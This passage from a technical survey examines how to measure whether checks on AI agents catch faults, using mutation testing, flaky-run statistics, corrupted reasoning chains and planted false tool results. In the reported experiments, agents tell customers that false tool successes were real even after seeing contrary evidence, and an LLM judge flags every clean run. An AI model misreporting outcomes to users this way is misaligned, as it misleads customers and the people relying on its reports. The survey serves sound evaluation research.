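The result for removed restrictions is hard to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the low scores to agents that only occasionally use a newly permitted tool. But by their definition, this operator deletes the restriction and leaves the tool uncallable, and none of the 126 mutants made a forbidden call. The operator that does permit a forbidden tool gives better evidence about dangerous permissions, and the task-success suite scored 0.568 on it.

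Even so, the full suite killed 100 of the 126 removed-restriction mutants under the outcome criterion. Removing the restriction may change how the attempts it used to block appear in the record, or the agents may have behaved differently from one run to the next.

### How flaky runs create false kills

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A flaky test can pass on the original program, fail on a mutant for unrelated reasons, and so appear to have detected the mutant. Cordy, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019), in *FlakiMe*, made ordinary tests fail at random 5% of the time and found that mutation scores changed by only 2% to 4%. Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019) found a similar effect without adding any flakiness, with scores differing by four percentage points on average between repeated runs. They reduced the number of mutants with an uncertain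 status by 79.4% by strategically re-running tests.

Agents probably have a bigger problem, because they can take a different route to the same result on any run. Suppose an agent follows its usual sequence of steps in 90% of runs and an equally valid one in the other 10%. A tester creates a mutant that changes nothing, runs it on ten requests, and counts it as killed if any run departs from the usual sequence. If the runs are independent, the chance of a false kill is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Cordy and colleagues use the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, for the chance that at least one of T flaky tests rejects a correct bug fix.

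Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduce this risk with a majority vote. They run each request three times on the original and three times on the mutant, and count a kill only if at least two of the mutant's runs differ from the original's majority result. With a 10% chance of a different route, the chance of a false kill on one request falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Over ten requests it is still 25%, and it rises quickly for less consistent agents:

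| Chance that a run takes a different route | False kill over ten requests, one run each | False kill over ten requests, two of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 7% |
| 10% | 65% | 25% |
| 30% | 97% | 91% |

Ten requests is realistic, since 29,601 runs work out to about nine requests per mutant. Suppose a suite really detects 50 of 100 mutants. If each of the other 50 has a 25% chance of a false kill, the score rises from 50% to about 62%.

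False kills could also have widened the gap between the suites in the workflow study. If the full suite falsely kills a harmless mutant, that mutant is added to the denominator and counts as a miss for every smaller suite that doesn't also kill it. The study also reused the original's three runs for every mutant, so an unusual set of runs would make many mutants look different from the original at once.

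### Statistical kill rules

Researchers who mutate neural networks ran into the same problem earlier. A network's accuracy varies slightly each time they train it, even if they change nothing. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) therefore trains the original network 20 times and the mutant 20 times. It counts the mutant as killed if the two sets of accuracies differ significantly (p < 0.05) and by at least half a standard deviation. The tool *MuFF* (2025) adopts the same rule.

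Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how consistent this rule is. They trained 200 copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and 200 more for each of five mutants with some of the training data deleted. They then repeatedly drew 20 copies from each group and applied the rule:

| Training data deleted | How often the rule declared a kill |
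|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% for unmutated networks is close to the error rate that a 5% threshold allows. The middle rows are more troubling, because two testers who followed the same procedure on the same mutant would often reach opposite verdicts. Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability of a kill instead of a yes or no. They start by treating every probability as equally likely, so after k kills in N comparisons the average estimate is (k + 1)/(N + 2). For example, 45 kills in 100 comparisons give 46/102, or 45%. They repeat this on resampled sets of networks to account for the limited number they trained.

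For agents, a tester can repeat runs instead of training. Under Bhardwaj's rule, a test suite kills a mutant if, in at least one scenario, the overall verdict changes, the pass rate differs significantly and by more than a set minimum, or the distribution of outputs or steps shifts. Allowing a kill in any scenario brings back the earlier problem. With ten scenarios and a 5% error rate in each, up to 40% of harmless mutants would count as killed on one criterion alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% per scenario would keep the total near 5% but require more runs.

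Three runs are too few for a test like this. Even if all three original runs pass and all three mutant runs fail, randomly dividing the six results into two groups of three would produce a split that clean, in either direction, 10% of the time. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by assessing the evidence after each one and stopping once it clearly favours "same" or "different". In Bhardwaj's experiments on detecting when an agent has got worse, the reduction was 78%.

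Measuring the original agent's variability may not be enough to correct for false kills, because a mutation can itself make behaviour less consistent. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2026) found this kind of flakiness in 54% of the 28 Python projects they studied.

Tambon and colleagues' comparison of unmutated networks suggests a simple control. A tester can include unmodified copies of the agent's specification among the mutants and report how many the suite "kills". Kahani and Bagherzadeh say they report the rate of flaky kills, but they give no figure. This control would help show whether the 100 kills of removed-restriction mutants came from the planted change or from ordinary variation between runs.

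## What happens after a reasoning step is corrupted

Jia and Mu name three outcomes when a model continues from a corrupted step. The model may ignore the error (silent bypass), repair it (self-correction), or build on it and reach a wrong answer (error propagation). A final-answer check can detect only error propagation, because the other two end in the right answer.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives examples from school maths problems. In one, a boy has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half of them away, and the planted step puts the sum at 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the planted step is 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large both used 33 instead of 89 and got the right total. Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo. Mistral Large never mentioned it, but had begun by proposing to correct any mistakes, so it is hard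 to tell whether it detected this one.

### How often the error reaches the answer

Jia and Mu ran their main experiment on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. They used three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks such as logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects). Of 11,390 questions, 7,691 had a correct answer with enough steps to alter, which gave 21,238 continuations:

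| Benchmark | Accuracy without planted errors | Error repaired | Error ignored | Error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% |

The last column shows the kill rate of an answer key on these mutants. The key would pass about 96% of altered chains on GSM8K and 59% on BBH. These are its miss rates if every altered chain counts as a corrupted run, though whether a repaired chain should count is debatable.

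On GSM8K, the model usually worked out the answer without using the altered number. On MMLU, it more often wrote out an objection, because the planted errors were about the answer options, and the model tends to discuss those one by one before choosing.

Errors reached the answer more often when they came earlier in the chain, partly because more steps could build on them. The rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through, 27.4% for errors halfway through and 22.5% for errors at three-quarters. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered. Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3, and the rates on a given task stayed within about four percentage points of each other.

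### Task difficulty and type of error

GSM8K was the easiest of the three benchmarks, but it was also the only one on which Jia and Mu had planted numerical errors, such as changing a 2 to a 7. On MMLU and BBH they had planted verbal errors, such as ruling out the correct option or reversing a conclusion. Either difference could explain the low rate on GSM8K, so they also planted verbal errors on GSM8K and numerical errors on harder tasks. The clearest comparison uses multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks:

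| Planted error | Reached the answer on GSM8K | Reached the answer on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. Their regression on all 28,584 continuations, including the new ones, attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to type. But in the table, the type of error makes a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic. This difference barely affects the regression because multistep arithmetic makes up only about 5% of the continuations. The regression also ranks multistep arithmetic as the hardest task, even though verbal errors reached the answer less often there than on MMLU.

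Numerical errors seem to be most harmful when the task is arithmetic. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating boolean expressions and counting objects, they carried through to the final answer slightly less often than verbal errors did.

Comparisons that keep the type of error fixed give better evidence for the effect of difficulty. Each of the five kinds of verbal error reached the answer 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BBH than on MMLU. Within MMLU, where every question has the same four-option format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

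An answer key misses the largest share of planted errors on the tasks the model finds easy, which are also the tasks on which most runs pass. Its mutation score on easy tasks is therefore a poor predictor of its score on hard ones.

### The unstable line between ignoring and repairing

Jia and Mu used a language model, Claude Haiku, to classify whether Gemma had ignored an error or repaired it. They then tried four versions of Haiku's instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had reached the right answer. Depending on the version, Haiku labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as ignoring the error.

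In a typical borderline case, the planted step gives `not(True)` as True, and Gemma then uses False without comment. Under the original instructions, using the correct value counted as a repair. Two human annotators who labelled 500 continuations counted such cases as ignoring the error. They agreed with each other on 97.4%, but their consensus matched the published labels on only 76.0%, mainly because the published labels included too many repairs.

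A stricter definition of repair would remove much of the ambiguity. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) counts a repair only if the model declares a mistake in the step right after the error and gets the following step right.

An answer key passes the run in either case, so its kill rate doesn't depend on where this line falls. However, the annotators also found scoring errors that affect the kill rate. Of 35 BBH continuations that Jia and Mu's scoring rule had marked as wrong, they judged that 40% had reached the right answer. The rule was unreliable for answers that were words or option letters. In a random sample, the annotators found that 24% of the BBH errors had carried through to the final answer, compared with 44% according to the published labels. Their figure was still higher than those for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the ordering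 holds, but the 40.9% in the table is probably too high.

### Reasoning-trained and larger models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on two other small models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate than Gemma to begin with, carried the error to the answer in 12.4% of cases on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had special training in reasoning, the rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because for DeepSeek they kept only chains with at least four steps. Still, the gap shows that the kill rate depends strongly on the model's ability to recover.

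All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested a wider range of models on GSM8K by giving each one the start of a solution containing one wrong equation. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2's fell only from 99% to 92%, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall. Each figure is based on 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance.

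The results also depend on the experimental procedure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, but in Jia and Mu's, only 12.4% of numerical errors on the same benchmark reached the model's answer. One possible reason is that Jia and Mu altered the model's own reasoning, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied the beginning of the benchmark's reference solution.

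*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) also found that models usually recovered. The researchers tested nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems that all nine could solve. They altered each model's own reasoning, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then sampled eight continuations from each altered chain. In nearly every case, most of the eight reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least often. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps, letting the model reason between them.

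The models often wrote "wait" or otherwise expressed doubt just after the inserted text. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase contained fewer of these expressions, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% on average as the models worked to recover. Comparing final answers with an answer key can't detect this extra length, though a process check could.

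Recovery is less reliable on problems near the limit of a model's ability. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, used competition maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved on some attempts but not others. They judged the first stretch of reasoning by making the model answer from it alone. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full attempt was 40% lower. Harder problems could explain some of this gap, since they would produce more errors at both stages, but a gap remained among problems of similar difficulty.

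Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 53 problems, each with a faulty first step. For most models, starting from the faulty step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points compared with starting from the question alone. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected. The researchers kept only first steps from which neither of two smaller models reached the right answer, so these steps were unusually hard to recover from.

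### When the model copies the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, identified a flaw in a common version of these experiments. The experimenter gives the model a complete chain of thought with some corrupted steps and asks for the answer. In benchmarks such as GSM8K, the chain usually ends with a line like "The answer is 18". If the experimenter leaves that line in, the model can copy it.

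To test this, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Two models had the following accuracy on GSM8K:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Accuracy was 95% or more when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and fell to 40% or less when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. This suggests that the models were mostly following the answer line. An experimenter who tested only the first condition might conclude instead that the models had ignored or repaired the errors.

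The same flaw can make the final reasoning steps seem much more important than they are. Corrupting the last third of the chain, including the answer line, lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

The effect fades in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. Garcia did not test the leading commercial models.

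Jia and Mu avoid the main problem by cutting the chain after the altered step, which removes the original answer line. But some of their planted steps state a wrong answer. On MMLU, steps that confidently asserted a wrong answer misled the model in 31.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for steps that contradicted a factual premise. Part of that gap could come from the model copying the stated answer.

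Copying could also explain part of the most dramatic result from Liao and colleagues. They took the model's own correct conclusion, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer's value by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. Starting a new attempt with this text as the first step lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. The altered text was nearly a full solution that pointed to a wrong number, so the experiment may measure copying as well as the damage an early error does.

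Garcia recommends three controls: asking the question without any chain, to confirm that the model needs one; recording where the chain states the answer; and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. If the chain has an explicit answer line, the experimenter should then repeat the experiment without that line.

A language model that grades reasoning can be misled in the same way if it confirms the answer instead of checking the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests for this by corrupting the chain and the answer separately. One version deletes the last quarter of the chain but keeps the correct answer, so a judge that looks only at the answer would accept it. Another replaces the correct value with the same wrong number throughout. If the judge accepts these chains more often than chains in which only the final answer is wrong, it is rewarding consistency.

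### Right answers after wrong conclusions

An error can also spread through the written reasoning without affecting the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the "thinking" that reasoning models write before their final reply. In one example, the planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model's thinking then reached an answer of $20, but its reply gave the correct answer, $18.

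Three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, and in 41% to 59% of cases on a harder maths benchmark. They openly corrected the error in less than 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B was more likely to correct the error openly, but it also gave some right answers after wrong conclusions.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally without writing this down. They found the same pattern on new problems the models could not have memorised, and when they hid the question and left only the corrupted thinking. Their results do not show whether ordinary, unedited reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer.

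The runs without planted errors matter most for estimating a miss rate. In at most 1.9% of them, the model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking but still gave the right answer. The highest rate was for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K. Its thinking reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of runs, and only about one in nine of those runs still ended in the right answer, compared with more than half when errors were planted.

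An answer key would have caught about 89% of the model's own wrong conclusions, but fewer than half of those that followed a planted error. This is probably because the planted errors were simple slips in problems the model could solve, while its own errors tended to occur on problems it couldn't. The comparison covers only wrong conclusions, so it doesn't show how often the model made a faulty step and still reached the right conclusion within its thinking.

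### False tool results

Agents also receive wrong information from their tools. An agent may then reason correctly and still reach a wrong outcome, as with the altered order total earlier, so a tester needs to know what evidence the agent had at the time.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted four kinds of false tool result in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and collected 1,191 runs from five models made by DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. In every case it used, the agent could have found evidence against the false result before relying on it.

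One of the faults concerns changes to a flight reservation. The agent requests a change, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. In their main analysis of this fault, 101 of 141 runs relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Of those 101 runs, 44 encountered contrary evidence at some point, but only 17 did so before first using the false information. The other 27 saw it only afterwards. The full breakdown is:

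| When the agent saw contrary evidence | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| Only after first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The overall failure rate of 72% therefore combines two problems. In 17 failed runs, the agent contradicted evidence it already had, which counts as corrupted reasoning under the definition used here. In the other 84, the agent trusted a tool that had reported success, which counts as corruption only if the procedure required the agent to confirm the change. Among agents that had seen the evidence in time, the failure rate was 30% (17 of 57).

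Models can also fail at the same rate for different reasons. DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.6-terra both relied on the false report in every run, but DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the contrary evidence, while GPT-5.6-terra saw it in 22 of its 25 runs, usually too late. GPT-5.6-luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. Small changes to the interface also matter. When He and colleagues removed a cue to re-read the reservation, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

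An agent can have the evidence in time and still not use it. Another fault changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound flight. The same tool response included the outbound flight, yet the agent relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

Agents that see the evidence late may still abandon a false report. With the flight-change fault, the agent saw the evidence late in 27 runs, and in 26 of them it no longer endorsed the report at the end. In another 17 runs, the agent saw the evidence in time but relied on the report anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the report at the end. He et al. distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing the consequences. An agent that corrects itself in its last message has revised its claim, but the customer may already have acted on the earlier one, and a reply-only judge would see only the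 correction.

Automated step judges had trouble making these distinctions. He and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on 120 faulty runs. One of the better judges, adapted from a tool called AgentRx, identified 82% of the runs in which the agent had relied on the fault, but it found the exact step where the agent first did so in only 45 of 88 cases. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the false result, compared with 8 of 39 runs with no planted fault. The judge often seems to have reacted to the false tool result itself, whether or not the agent had used it.

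## Equivalent mutants and the choice of denominator

To calculate a mutation score for an agent check, a tester has to decide which planted changes count as faults. In ordinary programs, a change usually counts if it makes the mutant behave differently from the original. For agents, the tester also has to decide whether behavior includes the procedure or only the final state. Suppose a tester deletes the eligibility check from the run that refunds €80. The customer still gets the correct refund, so if only the final state counts, the mutant is equivalent to its clean parent and should be left out of the denominator. If the procedure also counts, the mutant is a fault that the end-state check missed, and it should stay in.

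### Equivalence depends on the specification

A mutant is equivalent relative to a specification if it still meets every requirement that its parent met. The mutation score in Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* follows the classical formula and leaves out equivalent mutants, so it depends on which mutants the tester classifies as equivalent.

Ordinary software has a version of this problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) separates comparing the mutant with the original program from comparing it with a correct program, meaning one that does what the specification intends. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) gives an example where the two comparisons give different results. Two functions must return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the numbers directly, and the other sorts them and returns the first. Both are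 correct, but they can return different results for a list of four numbers. A test that used such a list to tell them apart would reject a correct program, because the specification covers only lists of three.

Schulte and colleagues also made small random changes to a bubble-sort program and examined 35 variants that passed its tests. All 35 met the specification, which was to print the numbers in order, separated by whitespace, but 29 were not equivalent to the original. Of these, 12 printed different whitespace and 17 differed only in their internal workings, for example by doing redundant computation. A tool that compares only outputs would not distinguish those 17 from the original, but killing the other 12 would require tests that reject correct sorting programs.

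With agents, the more serious risk is excluding real faults. Suppose a tester drops every mutant that leaves the required outcome intact. Every remaining mutant has a wrong outcome, so a perfect end-state check scores 100%, however many silent faults the tester dropped. Dropping these mutants presupposes that only outcomes matter, which is what the experiment was meant to test. In Mohammadi's testbed, this rule would remove 175 of the 300 planted faults.

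A tester could instead exclude no mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) does this for program code, partly because equivalent mutants are usually a negligible share of all mutants. The share may not be negligible for agents, which can often reword a step or take a different route without breaking any rule.

The kill criterion can also determine the denominator. The workflow study by Kahani and Bagherzadeh counts only the mutants that the full suite kills, so its denominator falls from 1,084 mutants to 1,010 under the outcome criterion, 983 under the coordination criterion and 177 under the forbidden-call criterion. For example, the customer-service workflow has four mutants, two for each of its two tools. Three count under the outcome criterion but only two under the coordination criterion, because one mutant makes the question-answering agent report that it can't answer,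 without changing which tools or handoffs the agents use.

The task-success suite's forbidden-call score of 0.503 therefore means that it killed 89 of 177 mutants, not half of all 1,084. The score is a reasonable measure of how often a suite provokes a forbidden call when the full suite shows that one is possible. It gives no information about the other 907 mutants, many of which had different faults.

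### Three scores from the same 100 mutants

Suppose a tester plants 100 changes in refund runs and grades the results with an end-state check:

| Planted change | Mutants | Check's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault that breaks the outcome | 45 | Reject |
| Fault that breaks the outcome | 10 | Pass |
| Silent fault | 30 | Pass |
| Harmless edit | 15 | Pass |

The check has killed 45 mutants, but its score depends on the denominator:

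| Denominator | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 mutants | 45/100 = 0.45 | What share of the planted changes did the check reject? |
| The 85 faults, silent ones included | 45/85 = 0.53 | What share of the corrupted runs did it detect? |
| The 55 faults that broke the outcome | 45/55 = 0.82 | What share of the wrong outcomes did it detect? |

Only the score of 0.53 gives the miss rate for corrupted runs, which is 47% because the check passed 40 of 85. The 0.82 is useful to a developer who wants to improve the check. For example, the check might compare the refund amount but not the payment card, and so miss refunds sent to the wrong card. Fixing all ten misses counted in the 0.82 would raise that score to 1, but would raise the 0.53 only to 55/85, or 0.65. The 0.45 is of little use by itself, because it depends on how many harmless edits the operators happen to produce.

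The 0.53 also depends on how many faults of each kind the tester chose to include. With 60 silent faults instead of 30, the same check would score 45/115, or 0.39. It's therefore better to report loud and silent faults separately: the check detected 45 of the 55 loud faults and none of the 30 silent ones.

The example assumes that every rejected mutant was faulty. In ordinary mutation testing, a reliable kill proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, because at least one test gave a different result. With agents, however, the check may reject a harmless edit, so a kill doesn't prove that the agent broke its specification. A tester who examines only the survivors will miss these mistaken rejections. If 5 of the 45 rejected mutants were harmless, the check detected 40 of 80 faults, and the correct score is 0.50.

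### Sorting the survivors

Three questions are enough to sort the mutants that a check passes:

1. **Does any step break the procedure, contradict the evidence or rest on an invalid inference?** If not, the mutant leaves the denominator, either as a harmless variation or as a valid alternative path.
2. **If a step is faulty, did the agent repair the error before it had any effect?** If so, the tester counts it separately as a repaired error.
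3. **If the agent didn't repair it, is the required outcome intact?** If so, the mutant is a silent fault. If not, it is a loud fault that the check can't see.

At the refund desk, the five results might look like this:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless variation | The agent looks up the same order twice |
| Valid alternative path | It checks eligibility before reading the policy, and the procedure requires both before a refund but in no particular order |
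| Repaired error | It requests the policy for an invented product code, gets an error, and requests the right policy before paying |
| Silent fault | It refunds a full-price order without checking eligibility |
| Loud fault the check can't see | It refunds the right amount to the wrong card, and the check compares only amounts |

People often misjudge whether a surviving mutant is equivalent. In the mutation-testing game that Straubinger and colleagues studied, a defender can claim that a surviving mutant is equivalent, and its creator must then either write a test that kills it or accept the claim. Creators accepted 1,000 such claims, but only 342 of the mutants were equivalent. The other 658 were real faults. Some creators may have accepted claims to move on quickly, since the game stops them from submitting new mutants until they respond. One Java class accounts for 379 of the 658 errors,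 but even without it, about 49% of the accepted claims were wrong.

Wrongly accepting a mutant as equivalent removes a missed fault from the denominator and makes the check look better. To guard against this, the tester can hide the check's verdicts from the sorters and give them a sample of the mutants it rejected along with the survivors. The sorters also need a way to record doubt. *ReTerm* (2026), which labels errors made by agents that work in a command-line terminal, has an "uncertain" label for cases where the evidence doesn't show whether an error occurred or whether a correction worked. If 10 of the 15 harmless edits in the example were labeled uncertain instead, the score would lie between 45/95 (0.47) and 45/85 (0.53).

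### Errors the agent repairs

If an agent requests a policy for an invented product code and then finds the right policy, the run still contains a faulty step, so it counts as corrupted under the definition used here. But rejecting the run would penalise the agent for a harmless mistake that it had corrected.

Labelling each step avoids some of this difficulty. For mathematical reasoning, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, but correct if it fixes the error or begins a sound new approach. The labels then show both the mistake and the recovery, which a single label for the whole run can't do. Repaired errors therefore need their own category.

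Researchers disagree about how much evidence a repair requires. *ReTerm* requires the error, a corrective action and later evidence that the correction worked. Neither the agent's claim of success nor a successful task is enough. *When to Intervene?* (2026) also requires evidence that the error has gone, but the agent need not have acknowledged or visibly targeted it. The choice could matter a lot on easy tasks such as Jia and Mu's school maths problems, where the model ignored nearly all the planted errors. Many of these might count as repairs under the broader rule, but none would under the stricter one.

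The repair must also come before the error has any effect. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which evaluates judges of computer-use agents, has a category for runs that achieve the goal but include an unrequested action that creates cost, risk, exposure or cleanup. An agent that refunds €80, notices that the limit is €72 and takes back €8 leaves the right balance but has already paid the customer the wrong amount. An agent that opens another customer's record by mistake can't undo the disclosure.

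Doing a required step late doesn't always repair the fault. Suppose the agent pays the refund, then checks eligibility and finds that the customer was eligible. This is still a silent fault, because the procedure required the check before any money moved.

Whether to include repaired errors in the score depends on what the score is for. If 6 of the 30 silent faults in the example turned out to be repaired errors, leaving them out would raise the score from 0.53 to 0.57 (45/79). That is the better figure for judging whether a check lets harmful runs through. Repaired errors should stay in for someone who wants to know how often agents make faulty steps, or who will train a model on every step of the passing runs. Reporting the number of repaired errors lets readers calculate either score.

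### Fixing the labels in advance

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the exclusion step. It studies gates, automated checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task, such as adding the required clauses to a contract. Its mutation operators edit work that a gate has already accepted, and each operator assigns a fixed label to its mutants. For example, an operator that empties a file always labels the result "defective". Other operators make changes that should leave the work correct.

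The gate's miss rate is the number of defective mutants it passes divided by the number of mutants labelled defective. By Theorem 10.2 in the paper, if each label depends only on the operator and the file before the edit, the denominator is fixed before the gate runs. The gate's verdicts can then change only the numerator, so the tester can't lower the miss rate by removing mutants that the gate missed.

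A corollary shows that without this safeguard, a tester who assumes that every mutant the gate passes is equivalent will measure a miss rate of zero, however bad the gate is. In the 100-mutant example, this assumption would remove all 55 survivors and give a score of 45/45. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that competent testers don't do this, because they judge equivalence against the specification.

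The theorem doesn't show that the labels are right or that the planted faults resemble real ones. It relies on the operator to make an edit that breaks a requirement, which can be hard to guarantee. For example, an AI agent created one mutant by changing an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0, supposedly so that the invoice would no longer match the other documents. The two numbers are equal, so the gate was right to pass the mutant.

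A later experiment revealed more labelling errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates until the gates detected every mutant in the original set, then froze them and tried new operators that keep a file's structure but remove its content. The gates passed 21 of 67 mutants labelled defective. A review found that seven of the 21 were mislabelled. One task, for instance, required that no test contain a hardcoded pause. The operator had emptied the test functions, which removed any pauses, so the file still met the requirement. Another task required type annotations in function signatures, which the operator had kept. Excluding the seven mislabelled mutants left 14 misses among 60 mutants, or 23.3%.

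This correction partly undoes the theorem's protection, because the review covered only mutants that the gates had passed. If any of the 46 rejected mutants were also mislabelled, the true miss rate is higher than 23.3%. The researchers have since adopted a rule, applied before the gate runs, that a content-removing operator may be used only where the requirement applies to all the content it removes.

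Even then, someone has to interpret the requirement. Ten of the 14 misses involve emptied collections. One task required every dataset's licence to be on an approved list, and a file with no datasets literally meets this requirement. The researchers count it as defective because an empty file doesn't serve the task's purpose. That seems sensible, but if those ten didn't count as faults, the miss rate would be 4 out of 50, or 8%.

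Agent runs need similar conditions. Deleting the eligibility check from a run that issues no refund doesn't break the rule about moving money, and Mohammadi applies this operator only to runs that issue one. The method works for edited replay, where the later steps are fixed. In live corruption, the agent may notice that the eligibility check is missing and perform it before issuing the refund, so no operator can guarantee a violation. The tester then has to label whether the completed run broke the rule, without looking at the outcome check's verdict.

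### A rule that fitted the mutants but not the agent

A process check can also make the opposite error of counting valid runs as faults. Mohammadi's eight original rules missed all 50 mutants in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. A ninth rule, written afterwards, required the agent to make the same calls in the same order as the scripted agent. It caught all 50 and flagged none of the clean runs.

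The rule did much worse on runs by a real agent. It flagged 27 of 47 runs that had reached the correct outcome and passed the other eight rules. The agent had escalated the case to a human more than once in 25 of the flagged runs, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two, with some runs counted in more than one group. A version of the rule that allowed extra calls still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check.

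The ten runs flagged only by the strict version were probably false alarms. A second escalation may waste a colleague's time, but the written procedure doesn't forbid it. The other 17 are harder to judge. The procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before moving money, and escalating moves none. But it also tells the agent to escalate when the customer isn't eligible, which could imply that the agent should check first. The share of these 47 runs that counts as corrupted is 0%, 36% or 57%, depending on the rule.

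The clean runs couldn't reveal this problem because the rule was copied from the script that produced them. A rule that states a condition, such as "no refund without an earlier eligibility check", allows more valid routes than a fixed sequence does. The tester still needs to try such a rule on runs from a real agent and read the runs it flags.

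## Scoring a check against matched clean runs

A mutation score is the share of faulty runs that a check flags, so it doesn't measure how often the check flags clean ones. This is harmless for an ordinary test suite, because the original program has to pass the suite before the tester plants any faults. But a language model that judges agent runs may flag clean runs too. Mohammadi gave 400 runs from the refund desk, 300 of them with a planted fault, to a judge running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The judge flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a mutation score of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs.

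The problem doesn't show up in F1, a common summary measure that is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of faulty runs the judge flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The 8B judge's F1 was 0.85, but a judge that flags every run would score about the same when three-quarters of the runs are faulty.

### Paired discrimination

The remedy is to run the check on each faulty run and on its clean parent, then subtract:

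paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

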